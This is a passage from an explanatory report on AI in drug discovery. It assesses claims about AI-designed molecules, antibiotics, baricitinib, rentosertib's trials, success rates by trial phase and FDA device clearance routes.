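A simple model shows why predictive validity can matter more than volume. Suppose a laboratory test scores each molecule, and the score has a correlation r with how much the molecule would help patients. If both follow a bell curve, the top scorer out of N molecules beats an average one, on average, by

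expected gain = r × m(N)

standard deviations. Here m(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a bell curve, which is 3.24 for a thousand draws and 4.86 for a million.

| Correlation with benefit in patients (r) | Gain from the best of 1,000 | Gain from the best of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.43 |

Testing a million molecules instead of a thousand raises the gain from 0.97 to 1.46. Testing only a thousand but raising the test's correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain to 1.62. Scannell and Jim Bosley made this argument in 2016, estimating that a change of 0.1 in the correlation could outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of molecules tested. So far AI has mostly increased the number tested. It could also raise the correlation, but only by learning from data that reflect what happens in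 people.

### Koller's argument about disease biology

Koller expects AI to transform medicine eventually, but she thinks the main obstacle is that nobody understands most diseases well enough. AI is getting very good at designing molecules for a given target, but in insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* she compares these molecules to "better keys" for the "wrong locks".

The history of drug failures supports her. Around 1991, about 40% of failures happened because the body did not absorb the drug properly or broke it down too fast. Companies began testing for this early, and by 2000 the share had fallen to about 10%. Yet most drugs that entered trials still failed. Among 640 drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008, 54% failed, and 57% of those failures were for lack of effect.

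Companies have also concentrated on familiar drug targets. About a quarter of the drug projects in the 2024 pipeline aimed at 37 targets, and the number of new targets entering it each year had fallen from about 100 before the pandemic to 30. In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, Bender (2021) recalled a forecast from 2001, just after the sequencing of the human genome, that the number of drug targets would grow at least tenfold.

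A drug may show no effect even when its target is right, because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue or the trial enrols too few patients. When AstraZeneca became stricter about choosing targets, checking that drugs reached the tissue and selecting patients, the share of its drug candidates that completed phase 3 successfully rose from 4% to 19%. Some of that gain probably came from better molecules and trials. Koller also has a commercial interest, since insitro's business is the kind of biology she says is missing.

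Her remedy is to measure how human cells respond when researchers change them. Switching off each of about 19,400 genes in several hundred cell types would take roughly 10 million experiments. Researchers have so far made about 10,000 distinct changes in fewer than 100 types of cell or culture. Deep Phenotype estimates the shortfall at about a thousandfold, not counting combinations of genes, doses or stages of disease.

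### The case for better models

The optimists reply that a good enough model can fill the gaps. AlphaFold did not need a measured structure for every protein because it learned rules that apply to all of them. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, argues that predicting how human cells respond to any disease-causing change is the key to finding targets faster. In an early sign that this is possible, a model called X-Cell, trained on millions of altered cells, made useful predictions for a type of human immune cell it had not been trained on. Koller's side answers that researchers could pool protein data from all of life because folding works in much the same way in all species, whereas brain diseases such as Alzheimer's are largely specific to humans. The two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's reproduce only about 30%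 of the protein changes seen in patients.

Work on the molecules themselves has progressed quickly. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun out of Google DeepMind, published results for its drug design system, IsoDDE, in February 2026, as reported in Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

| Task | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a small molecule in a protein, cases least like the training data | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
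| Placing an antibody on its target with high accuracy | 39% of cases | AlphaFold 3: 17% |
| Binding strength, correlation with laboratory values (FEP+ set) | 0.85 | Physics simulation: 0.78 |
| Binding strength, correlation with laboratory values (OpenFE set) | 0.73 | Physics simulation: 0.72 |
| Finding pockets that open only when a drug binds (1 is perfect) | 0.17 | P2Rank, an open tool: 0.10 |

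The first row is the most impressive because it tests new kinds of molecule, where a model cannot rely on memorized examples. Boltz-2 scored only 0.62 on the OpenFE set the year before, so AI caught up with physics simulation on that set within about a year. The last row shows that hidden pockets remain hard to find.

In Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'*, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who builds open versions of AlphaFold, called Isomorphic's IsoDDE a major advance but said that outsiders know nothing of the details. Isomorphic has not released the system, so scientists elsewhere disagree about whether its lead comes from better methods or private data.

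In October 2026 the company went further. An enthusiastic report in the Chinese outlet 新智元, *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷* (2026), says a design agent received a specification for an unnamed "Target D" that covered binding, selectivity, solubility and the ability to enter cells. Within two to four days, according to the report, the agent produced molecules that beat reference compounds from the literature that had taken chemists three to five years to develop. This is better evidence than a binding score because the molecules had to meet several requirements at once and scientists tested them in the laboratory. But it shows only that the system found good starting points faster. Until the company names the target, nobody outside the company can tell how hard the problem was or whether hitting that target treats a disease.

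Faster design also shortens only the early part of the work. Koller's team estimates that about nine years pass between choosing a candidate and launching the drug, and that AI could cut 12 to 18 months, or 11% to 17%, from that. Much of the rest is spent treating patients and waiting for results. Fortune's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions* (July 2025) reported that the company was preparing for its first human trials. When it raised $5 billion on 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease and said it was still moving its first drugs towards trials. Delays of this length are ordinary in drug development, but nobody has yet tested the company's molecules in patients.

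### The molecule designed in 21 days

In September 2019 the company Insilico Medicine reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that its AI had designed new inhibitors of DDR1, an enzyme involved in organ scarring, in 21 days. DDR1 is a kinase, a type of enzyme that many cancer drugs block. The researchers trained a generative model on known DDR1 inhibitors, other kinase inhibitors and patented molecules. The model produced 30,000 designs, which the researchers filtered to choose six to make. Four blocked DDR1 in the test tube, two of those also worked in cells, and the researchers tested one in mice. Making and testing the molecules brought the total to 46 days.

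The mouse experiment measured how long the molecule stayed in the body, not whether it treated any disease, but many news stories described the molecule as a drug designed in three weeks.

A few months later, the chemists Pat Walters and Mark Murcko published the more damaging criticism in the same journal. They pointed out that the best molecule closely resembled ponatinib, a leukaemia drug on the market since 2012 that was already known to block DDR1 strongly. The main change was to replace one chemical group with a common substitute. Since ponatinib was in the training data, the model had probably produced a small variation on it, a problem similar to data leakage. Walters and Murcko asked that papers on generated molecules include the most similar molecules from the training data.

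The experiments were sound. Human chemists also make drugs by modifying existing ones, and a program that does so quickly is useful. But the result could not show that the AI would find inhibitors for a target with no known drug like ponatinib to start from. Insilico's later drug rentosertib, which acts on a different protein and has been given to patients, is a much better test of the company's methods.

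### Antibiotics found by AI

AI is better suited to finding antibiotics than most other drugs. The target is a bacterium, and researchers can see in a dish within a day whether a compound stops it growing. A compound that kills bacteria in a dish may still be toxic or fail to reach the infection, but laboratory tests reflect the patient's illness more closely for infections than for, say, dementia.

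The best-known example is halicin, which a team at MIT led by James Collins and Regina Barzilay reported in the journal *Cell* in February 2020. The team tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network on the results. The network then scored about 6,000 compounds that companies had developed for other diseases. The team tested the 99 highest-scoring compounds, and 51 of them stopped the bacteria growing, about ten times the rate in the training set. One of them was halicin, which had once been studied for diabetes. Its structure was unlike those of existing antibiotics, and it worked in infected mice.

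A group led by Jonathan Stokes at McMaster University used the same approach against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a hospital germ that resists many drugs, and reported the compound abaucin in 2023. Later models designed new molecules. In 2025 the Collins group generated more than 36 million candidates, had 24 made and found seven that worked against bacteria. Drug Target Review (2026) describes a short protein fragment, WP-CAMPER1, that an AI system called CAMPER designed against MRSA, a drug-resistant form of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*.

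| Molecule | Reported | What the AI did | Furthest test in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halicin | 2020 | Picked it from about 6,000 existing compounds | Treated two infections in mice |
| Abaucin | 2023 | Picked it from about 6,700 existing compounds | Controlled a wound infection in mice |
| NG1 and DN1 | 2025 | Designed them | Treated gonorrhoea (NG1) and an MRSA skin infection (DN1) in mice |
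| WP-CAMPER1 | 2026 | Designed it | Reduced MRSA on the skin of mice |

In mice, a cream containing WP-CAMPER1 cut the number of bacteria about 300-fold in an experiment on preventing infection. In an established infection, which is closer to what a doctor sees, a mirror-image version of WP-CAMPER1 cut the number about 23-fold.

At the start of 2026, almost six years after the halicin paper, neither halicin nor abaucin had entered a human trial as an antibiotic. That does not show that the AI chose badly, because new antibiotics earn little when doctors hold them in reserve. The company Achaogen went bankrupt in 2019, a year after regulators approved its antibiotic. Headlines saying that AI has discovered a new antibiotic have been true several times, but no patient has received one of those drugs. The laboratory results support a narrower claim, that AI finds active and unusual compounds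 at a much higher rate than random testing does.

### Baricitinib for COVID-19

Baricitinib is the clearest case of an AI-aided suggestion that went on to save lives. Eli Lilly already sold it for rheumatoid arthritis. On 4 February 2020, scientists at BenevolentAI, a London company, proposed it for COVID-19 in a letter to the *Lancet*. They had used a knowledge graph, a database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases, built partly by software that extracts them from scientific papers. They were looking for approved drugs that might stop the virus entering lung cells, and focused on AAK1, a protein that helps cells take in material from outside. Of the 378 AAK1 inhibitors in the database, 47 were approved medicines and six blocked the protein strongly. The scientists chose baricitinib because an ordinary dose might be enough to block AAK1.

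Three large randomised trials then tested it in hospital patients.

| Trial | Patients | Primary endpoint | Deaths within 28 days: baricitinib / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2, 2020 | 1,033 | Met: recovery in 7 days instead of 8 | 5.1% / 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER, 2021 | 1,525 | Missed: worsening or death, 27.8% against 30.5% | 8% / 13% |
| RECOVERY, 2022 | 8,156 | Met: deaths | 12% / 14% |

COV-BARRIER found a large fall in deaths among patients given baricitinib, but the trial was not designed to measure deaths, so the result needed confirming. The University of Oxford's RECOVERY trial confirmed the benefit but found a smaller one, a 13% lower death rate. Most patients in RECOVERY were already taking a steroid, so this benefit was in addition to that of the best existing treatment. Combining nine trials with almost 12,000 patients gives a reduction of about 20%. The FDA approved baricitinib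 for hospitalised adults with COVID-19 in May 2022.

The AI deserves limited credit. It helped scientists suggest baricitinib as a treatment within weeks of the outbreak, and this encouraged doctors to try it. But other people invented the drug, established its dose and safety, and proved that it worked. The reason for choosing it, that it might keep the virus out of cells, may also have been wrong or secondary. The trials did not test that effect. Baricitinib also calms the immune system, and two other treatments that do so, dexamethasone and tocilizumab, reduced deaths from COVID-19 too. BenevolentAI's scientists had pointed to the drug's effect on inflammation in a second article that February.

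Somebody else might well have tried a similar drug. That same month, doctors in Wuhan began a small trial of ruxolitinib, which blocks the same immune signals. The AI probably helped people reach a good idea sooner rather than finding one they would have missed, but an early start is valuable in a pandemic.

### A treatment proposed by an AI research agent

Newer systems do more of the reasoning. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced that its system Robin had found a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Some of Robin's AI agents read the literature, proposed a cause of the disease to target, suggested a laboratory test and listed drugs to try. Human scientists ran the experiments, another agent analysed the data, and Robin used the results to propose the next round of experiments.

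The proposed cause was that cells at the back of the eye fail to clear away waste. Robin's best candidate was ripasudil, a glaucoma eye drop used in Japan. It increased the uptake of waste in cultured retinal cells, and a follow-up experiment on gene activity suggested a possible mechanism. FutureHouse said nobody had proposed the drug for the dry form of the disease, but researchers had already studied blocking the same enzymes in the wet form, so the idea was a modest step from known work.

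Scientists tested the prediction in a laboratory, a step missing from many AI claims. But the same system had chosen both the theory and the test, so if clearing waste is not what preserves sight, a strong laboratory result is little evidence that the drug would help patients. The announcement included no tests in animals or patients. The evidence was roughly comparable to that for using baricitinib against COVID-19 in February 2020, when there was an approved drug and a plausible reason to try it, but no evidence of benefit in people. A proper test would take longer than it did for COVID-19, because dry macular degeneration develops over years and a trial would have to follow patients long enough to see whether those on the drug lose less of their sight.

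## Human trials of AI-discovered drugs

More than a hundred drugs credited to AI have entered human trials, but the FDA has not yet approved any of them as a new medicine. Both statements depend on which drugs count as AI-discovered. There is no official definition, so companies and list-makers decide for themselves.

### What counts as AI-discovered

A company may call its drug AI-discovered because software chose the target, designed the molecule, or helped at some other step. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, included a drug if its developer had publicly credited AI with a substantial part of the work, so a press release can be enough to get a drug onto the list.

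| What AI did | Example | Furthest stage by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib, for lung scarring | Phase 3 trial under way |
| Chose the target | BEN-2293, for eczema | Failed in phase 2 |
| Improved a molecule for a known target | GB-0895, for asthma | Phase 3 trials under way |
| Helped physics simulations find a molecule for a known target | Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Phase 3 succeeded, FDA decision due in early 2027 |
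| Suggested a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib, for COVID-19 | Approved in 2022 |

Under the strictest definition of an AI-discovered drug, the leading candidate has only just entered phase 3, although doctors already prescribe a treatment that meets the loosest. Some uses of AI fit none of these rows. For example, Moderna and Merck are running a phase 3 cancer trial that uses AI to choose what to target in each patient's tumour. Primack and Rychlewski call this perhaps the most notable late-stage application.

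Zasocitinib has the strongest trial results, but its description as AI-discovered is also the most disputed. The pill treats plaque psoriasis, a skin disease caused by an overactive immune system, by blocking TYK2, a protein that passes on immune signals. Nimbus Therapeutics found it by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with physics simulations and machine learning, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, and the Japanese company Takeda is now developing it. TYK2 was already a known target. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug" for a compound identified in 2020.

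Two phase 3 trials of zasocitinib enrolled 693 and 1,108 adults in 21 countries, according to ChemXplore's *Takeda’s Zasocitinib*. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Zasocitinib also beat apremilast, an older pill (Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026)). Side effects occurred in 62% of patients on zasocitinib and 47% on placebo, with colds and acne among the most frequent.

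A further trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, a pill already on the market that also blocks TYK2. More than 35% of the patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with about 14% of those on deucravacitinib, Dermatology Times reported. Beating an existing drug that works the same way is stronger evidence than beating a placebo. None of these trials compared zasocitinib with the injected antibodies that many people with severe psoriasis take.

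If zasocitinib counts as an AI-discovered drug, then AI has helped to produce a drug that works in large randomised trials. The trials support using computers to design a better molecule, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can find new causes of disease, since people already knew that blocking TYK2 helps.

The same definition has to apply to failures. Schrödinger, another company whose design software relies on physics, stopped developing its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients in a phase 1 trial died from the treatment. A list that includes zasocitinib because of how Nimbus designed it should include SGR-2921 too.

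Loose definitions also make it hard to tell how fast the field is growing. IntuitionLabs cites an industry outlet, Medspark, which counted over 173 AI-designed programmes in trials in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. But a 2024 study by Boston Consulting Group researchers found 67 AI-discovered drugs still in trials in 2023. If that count is right, the number has grown two- or threefold, not sevenfold.

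### Success rates by phase

That BCG study, by Jayatunga and colleagues, also produced the most quoted success rates. The researchers searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies founded on AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. These included vaccines, old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, and drugs aimed at targets that AI had chosen. About half of the trials were in cancer. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review, gives the counts behind the rates.

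| | Drugs with a result | Successful | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 24 | 21 | 87.5% | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| Phase 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 28% to 40%, depending on the source |

The phase 1 result is unlikely to be due to chance, because even the low end of its confidence interval is above the industry range. IQVIA's newer figure of 75% supports the same conclusion.

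The phase 2 result is compatible with AI drugs doing much worse or much better than others. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook compared the 40% success rate with an industry average of 29% and concluded that AI companies were ahead. Others compare it with a historical average of about 40% and see no difference. Even against the lower average, the evidence of an advantage is weak, because ten drugs that each had a 28% chance of success would produce at least four successes about 30% of the time. Reliably telling a true rate of 40% from one of 28% would take phase 2 results from roughly 120 drugs.

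The phase 1 advantage may also come from the choice of targets rather than from AI. In an earlier article, *AI in small-molecule drug discovery*, Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues found that over 60% of the targets AI companies had disclosed belonged to well-known classes, such as enzymes. Earlier drugs have already revealed many of the safety problems with such targets, so a new molecule is less likely to cause unexpected ones. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues make this objection and add that success with familiar biology in phase 1 does not carry over to phase 2. A fairer test would compare AI-designed drugs with conventional ones aimed at the same targets.

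*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that the data also come largely from the companies themselves. Companies announce successful trials immediately but may take a long time to disclose that they have dropped a drug. The decision to continue after phase 1 is also partly commercial, and a start-up with one or two drugs and investors to satisfy has more reason to continue than a large company with fifty.

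If AI companies were simply pushing weak drugs forward, though, we would expect those drugs to fail unusually often in phase 2, and so far they have not. Taken at face value, the phase 1 and phase 2 success rates mean that 35% of AI drugs entering phase 1 get through phase 2 (0.875 × 0.40), compared with 13% for the whole industry on Citeline's figures (0.473 × 0.280). But the 40% phase 2 rate comes from only ten drugs. If the true rate were 12%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the 35% would fall to about 11%.

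A newer analysis covers more drugs but has little more to say about phase 2. Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a study for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, counted drugs from AI companies that had entered trials by December 2025. IntuitionLabs gives the results:

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in human trials, from 63 companies | 117 | 100% |
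| Completed phase 1 | 60 | 51.3% |
| Completed phase 2 | 8 | 6.8% |

The 6.8% mostly reflects how recently the drugs entered trials. A drug that finished phase 1 in 2025 has not had time to finish phase 2. A drug can also complete a phase without passing it, so the 6.8% is not a success rate. It is easily mistaken for one, especially as it is close to the 6.7% of all drug programmes that go from phase 1 to approval.

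The count of eight is lower than the ten drugs with phase 2 results that Jayatunga and colleagues had found two years earlier, so the two studies must have counted different things. Haque and colleagues also found that companies took a median of 6.5 years from their founding to their first phase 1 trial. Advertised design times of a year or two leave out the years spent building the software and the laboratory.

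### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine, the company behind the 21-day DDR1 molecule, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it.

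Insilico's software compared data from scarred and healthy tissue, combined the data with scientific papers and patents, and ranked possible targets. TNIK, a protein involved in several signals that drive scarring, was first on one of its lists. A generative model then designed molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested them. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate, and also reports a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people. A lead investigator of the later trials says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. If so, this is a much harder test of AI than the DDR1 molecule was, because the link between target and disease was new and there was no similar drug for the model to imitate.

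The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. The primary endpoint was safety, measured as the share of patients who had at least one adverse event. An adverse event is any medical problem that arises during treatment, whatever its cause. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives the figures for each group.

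| | Placebo | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg once a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Patients with any adverse event | 12 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The trial met its safety endpoint, since adverse events were about as common with the drug as without it. Serious adverse events were more common on the top dose, affecting seven of 18 patients, against three of 17 on placebo. If the drug had no effect on serious events, a gap at least that large in that direction would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The difference therefore isn't proof of harm, but it needs watching in a larger trial.

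Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. IntuitionLabs reports that seven patients stopped because of liver problems, and that four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. In the top-dose group, 67% of patients completed the treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group. PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, said in *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) that all adverse events cleared up after patients stopped the drug and that there were no serious safety issues. The claim of no serious safety issues is hard to reconcile with seven serious events among 18 people, unless the investigators judged that the drug had caused none of them.

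The result that made headlines was a secondary endpoint, forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the top dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 mL on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). An average rise is striking because lung capacity normally only falls in this disease.

However, the question is whether the drug did better than placebo, and that depends on the gap between the groups, which is 118.7 mL. Its margin of error can be estimated from the two published intervals. Each extends about 90 mL either side of its average, and the uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

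√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL

By this rough calculation, the difference could plausibly be anything from about 10 mL in favour of placebo to about 250 mL in favour of rentosertib. The lung result therefore falls slightly short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. The trial was not designed to meet that standard for lung capacity.

There are other reasons for caution about the trial. The 98.4 mL comes from the best of three doses, and testing more doses makes it more likely that one will look good by luck. A third of the top-dose group did not finish treatment, and those who dropped out may have been doing worse than those who stayed. Twelve weeks is short for a disease that develops over years. Forced vital capacity is a surrogate endpoint for survival. The researchers called the results on patients' quality of life "largely inconclusive", although the hospital's statement reported a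 two-point improvement.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is real. Insilico reports that the improvement grew with the dose. Blood levels of proteins linked to scarring also fell in patients on the top dose, and these changes correlated with the changes in lung capacity. Researchers would expect these results if the drug blocked TNIK and TNIK contributed to the disease.

But conventional drugs have given similar signals at the same stage. *ERS Congress 2025* reports that in a phase 2a trial of buloxibutid, lung capacity rose by 23 mL over 36 weeks in treated patients and fell by 114 mL in the control group, a difference of 137 mL. It also reports a gain of 188 mL with rentosertib, almost twice the real figure for the top-dose group. That figure appears to come from the top-dose patients who were not on standard drugs, whose capacity rose by 187.8 mL.

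In a statement, Insilico Medicine called the trial the industry's first "proof-of-concept clinical validation" of AI-driven drug discovery. That is fair as a description of a promising first signal in patients, but too strong as a claim that the drug works. The company's own scientists wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that no drug discovered with AI had yet successfully completed clinical testing.

### Rentosertib's phase 3 trial

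The phase 3 trial, which will randomly assign about 320 patients to rentosertib or placebo for 52 weeks, should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the trial's "initiation" on 7 July 2026, when it had registered the trial but not begun recruiting. On 9 September, the company announced that the first patient had received a dose that month.

Whether 320 patients are enough depends on how well the drug works. For a measurement like lung capacity, the formula for a trial's size becomes 16s²/d² patients per arm, where s is the standard deviation (how much patients differ) and d is again the difference to detect. The phase 2a intervals imply a standard deviation of about 180 mL. With 160 patients in each arm, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 57 mL, roughly half of what phase 2a found. Patients' results will probably vary more after a year than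 after 12 weeks, so the smallest difference the trial could detect this reliably may be larger.

Bristol Myers Squibb recently ran a much larger trial of a conventional drug for the same disease, testing admilparant in about 1,255 patients over 52 weeks (Johnson 2026, *ALOFT-IPF*). By the same formula, that trial could detect a difference of about 35 mL. The lower dose met the primary endpoint, but twice that dose did not reach statistical significance, even though each was tested in more than 400 patients. The ranking of three doses with 18 patients each is therefore not very reliable.

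According to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), Insilico expects first results in December 2029 and, if all goes well, approval in September 2030. The company identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the drug would reach patients nearly 11 years later. Insilico says that finding a candidate normally takes two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years. After that, its chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov told reporters, development moves at the usual pace.

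### Drugs that failed

Several earlier drugs also made news as AI successes before their trials ended badly.

| Drug and developer | Disease | Early claim | Trial result | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed in under a year instead of about 4.5 | Did not meet the phase 1 trial's criteria | Dropped, as Sumitomo disclosed in January 2022 |
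| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | AI found the target | Safe, but no clear effect on itch or inflammation | Failed in April 2023, followed by job cuts |
| REC-994, Recursion | Leaky blood vessels in the brain | Brain lesions shrank in more patients than on placebo | Safe, with little evidence of benefit | Dropped in May 2025 |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Discovered with the company's AI platform | Missed its efficacy endpoint in phase 1b | Dropped, and the company turned to partnerships |

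DSP-1181 was the first widely reported AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020, and the BBC called it a world first. AI may well have helped Exscientia design the molecule faster, as claimed, but its target, a serotonin receptor, had long been known, so the trial mainly tested the molecule. IntuitionLabs reports that the drug failed to meet the trial's criteria, while *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* says its safety profile was favourable. Both may be right, because a phase 1 trial can check how much of a drug reaches the blood and how long it stays there, as well as its safety. Exscientia's chief executive later said that his company had only been responsible for designing the molecule and that Sumitomo had made the clinical decisions.

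BenevolentAI used AI to choose the target of BEN-2293, a family of proteins involved in itch and inflammation. It relied on its knowledge graph, the kind of database that had pointed it to baricitinib. In a phase 2a trial, 91 adults with eczema used BEN-2293 ointment or a comparison for 28 days. The drug was safe, but it missed both endpoints that measured whether it worked. Within weeks the company announced that it would cut up to 180 jobs. The same approach had succeeded with baricitinib, which saved lives, but in that case it had chosen among medicines that doctors already knew how to use.

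Recursion's REC-994 is the most useful comparison for rentosertib because its phase 2 results looked similar. The trial met its safety goal, and on a secondary measure, 50% of patients on the highest dose had smaller brain lesions, compared with 28% on placebo. But overall there was little evidence that the drug worked. The lesion result was not enough to justify a larger trial, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, along with two others in trials.

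Verge Genomics' drug VRG50635 shows how a blood marker can give early warning of failure. Damaged nerve cells release a protein called neurofilament light chain into the blood. Researchers expected its level to fall if the drug protected the cells, but it rose. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks.

These failures show that early claims about speed and new targets were poor guides to what happened in patients. They do not show that AI drugs are worse than others. About 72% of all drug programmes that enter phase 2 fail there, so some AI drugs were bound to fail. For two of the four drugs, BEN-2293 and VRG50635, the developers had relied on AI to understand the disease as well as to speed up chemistry, and neither drug showed an effect. This fits Koller's argument that biology is the harder problem,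 although two drugs are far too few to confirm it.

### Other drugs in trials

Generate:Biomedicines, an American company, reached phase 3 before Insilico did. Its drug GB-0895 is an antibody meant to treat severe asthma with one injection every six months. It targets TSLP, a protein that helps trigger inflammation in the airways. IntuitionLabs reports that the drug's first phase 3 trial started on 3 December 2025, while AIAIAI.FYI reports the first dose in January 2026. Insilico's claim to have the world's first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug therefore depends on how much of the work generative AI must do for a drug to qualify.

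An approved antibody, tezepelumab, already blocks TSLP, so AI's main contribution was improving a known kind of drug. The company says it used AI to make its antibody bind more tightly and last longer. In a phase 1 trial with 96 patients, the antibody's half-life was about 89 days, so about a quarter would remain in the body after six months. The two phase 3 trials are due to enrol 786 people each. Their main results, due in late 2028 or early 2029, should arrive before rentosertib's. If the trials succeed, patients may mainly gain convenience, unless the drug also prevents more asthma attacks than tezepelumab does.

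Several drugs at earlier stages have given encouraging results, mostly without a comparison group:

- Recursion's REC-4881 treats an inherited disease that fills the bowel with polyps. In 12 patients, the amount of polyp tissue fell by a median of 43% after 13 weeks. Everyone in the trial knew they were taking the drug.
- Iambic Therapeutics' IAM1363 shrank tumours in 28% of 18 patients with a type of cancer driven by the protein HER2, some of whom had already taken other HER2 drugs. That is five people, and the confidence interval runs from about 10% to 53%.
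- Schrödinger's SGR-1505 produced a response in 22% of patients with lymphoma that had returned or resisted treatment.

Trials of cancer drugs can provide useful evidence without a placebo group, because advanced tumours seldom shrink on their own. But tumour shrinkage is a surrogate endpoint, and patients in such small trials may differ from those who will later take the drug. For the polyp drug, a placebo group would help show how much the amount of polyp tissue changes without treatment.

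Companies also end trials for commercial reasons, even when the drug has not failed. Absci's ABS-101, an antibody for bowel inflammation, lasted longer in the body than earlier antibodies of its kind, as intended. In November 2025, Absci decided to look for a partner rather than pay for further development itself. A success rate based on whether drugs move forward would probably count ABS-101 as a failure, even though its design worked.

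### Isomorphic Labs' first human trials

Isomorphic Labs has some of the strongest published results in computational drug design, but it has repeatedly put off testing its drugs in people. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first said that AI-designed drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of 2025. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he moved the date to the end of 2026.

Investors kept funding the company in the meantime. In May 2026, when it had not named a drug candidate, it raised $2.1 billion, which by one estimate was 87% of the venture capital that AI drug companies disclosed in the first half of the year. By early December it had raised another $5 billion but had still not announced a first patient.

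A year's delay is weak evidence of whether the drugs will work. A company may hold a candidate back to improve it or to finish animal safety tests, which is better than starting a trial with a weak molecule just to meet a deadline. But the missed date is a reason to give little weight to such forecasts, including those about approvals.

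## What a regulator's authorisation proves

A regulator's authorisation allows a company to sell a drug or device. Announcements often treat it as proof that the product helps patients, which is roughly right for drugs, because the FDA normally approves one only after trials have shown a benefit. Most AI devices, however, reached the American market after their makers showed that they were as safe and effective as a device already on sale.

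### The three American routes for devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether a similar device already exists (IntuitionLabs, *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, 2026). Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted how many entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had taken each route by the end of June 2026.

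| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as the old one | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | Safety rules for this kind of device can control its risks, and it works as intended | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Clinical data show that it is safe and effective | 21 (1.3%) |

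For a 510(k), the maker names an older device, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. For AI software, the evidence is often a test on stored cases.

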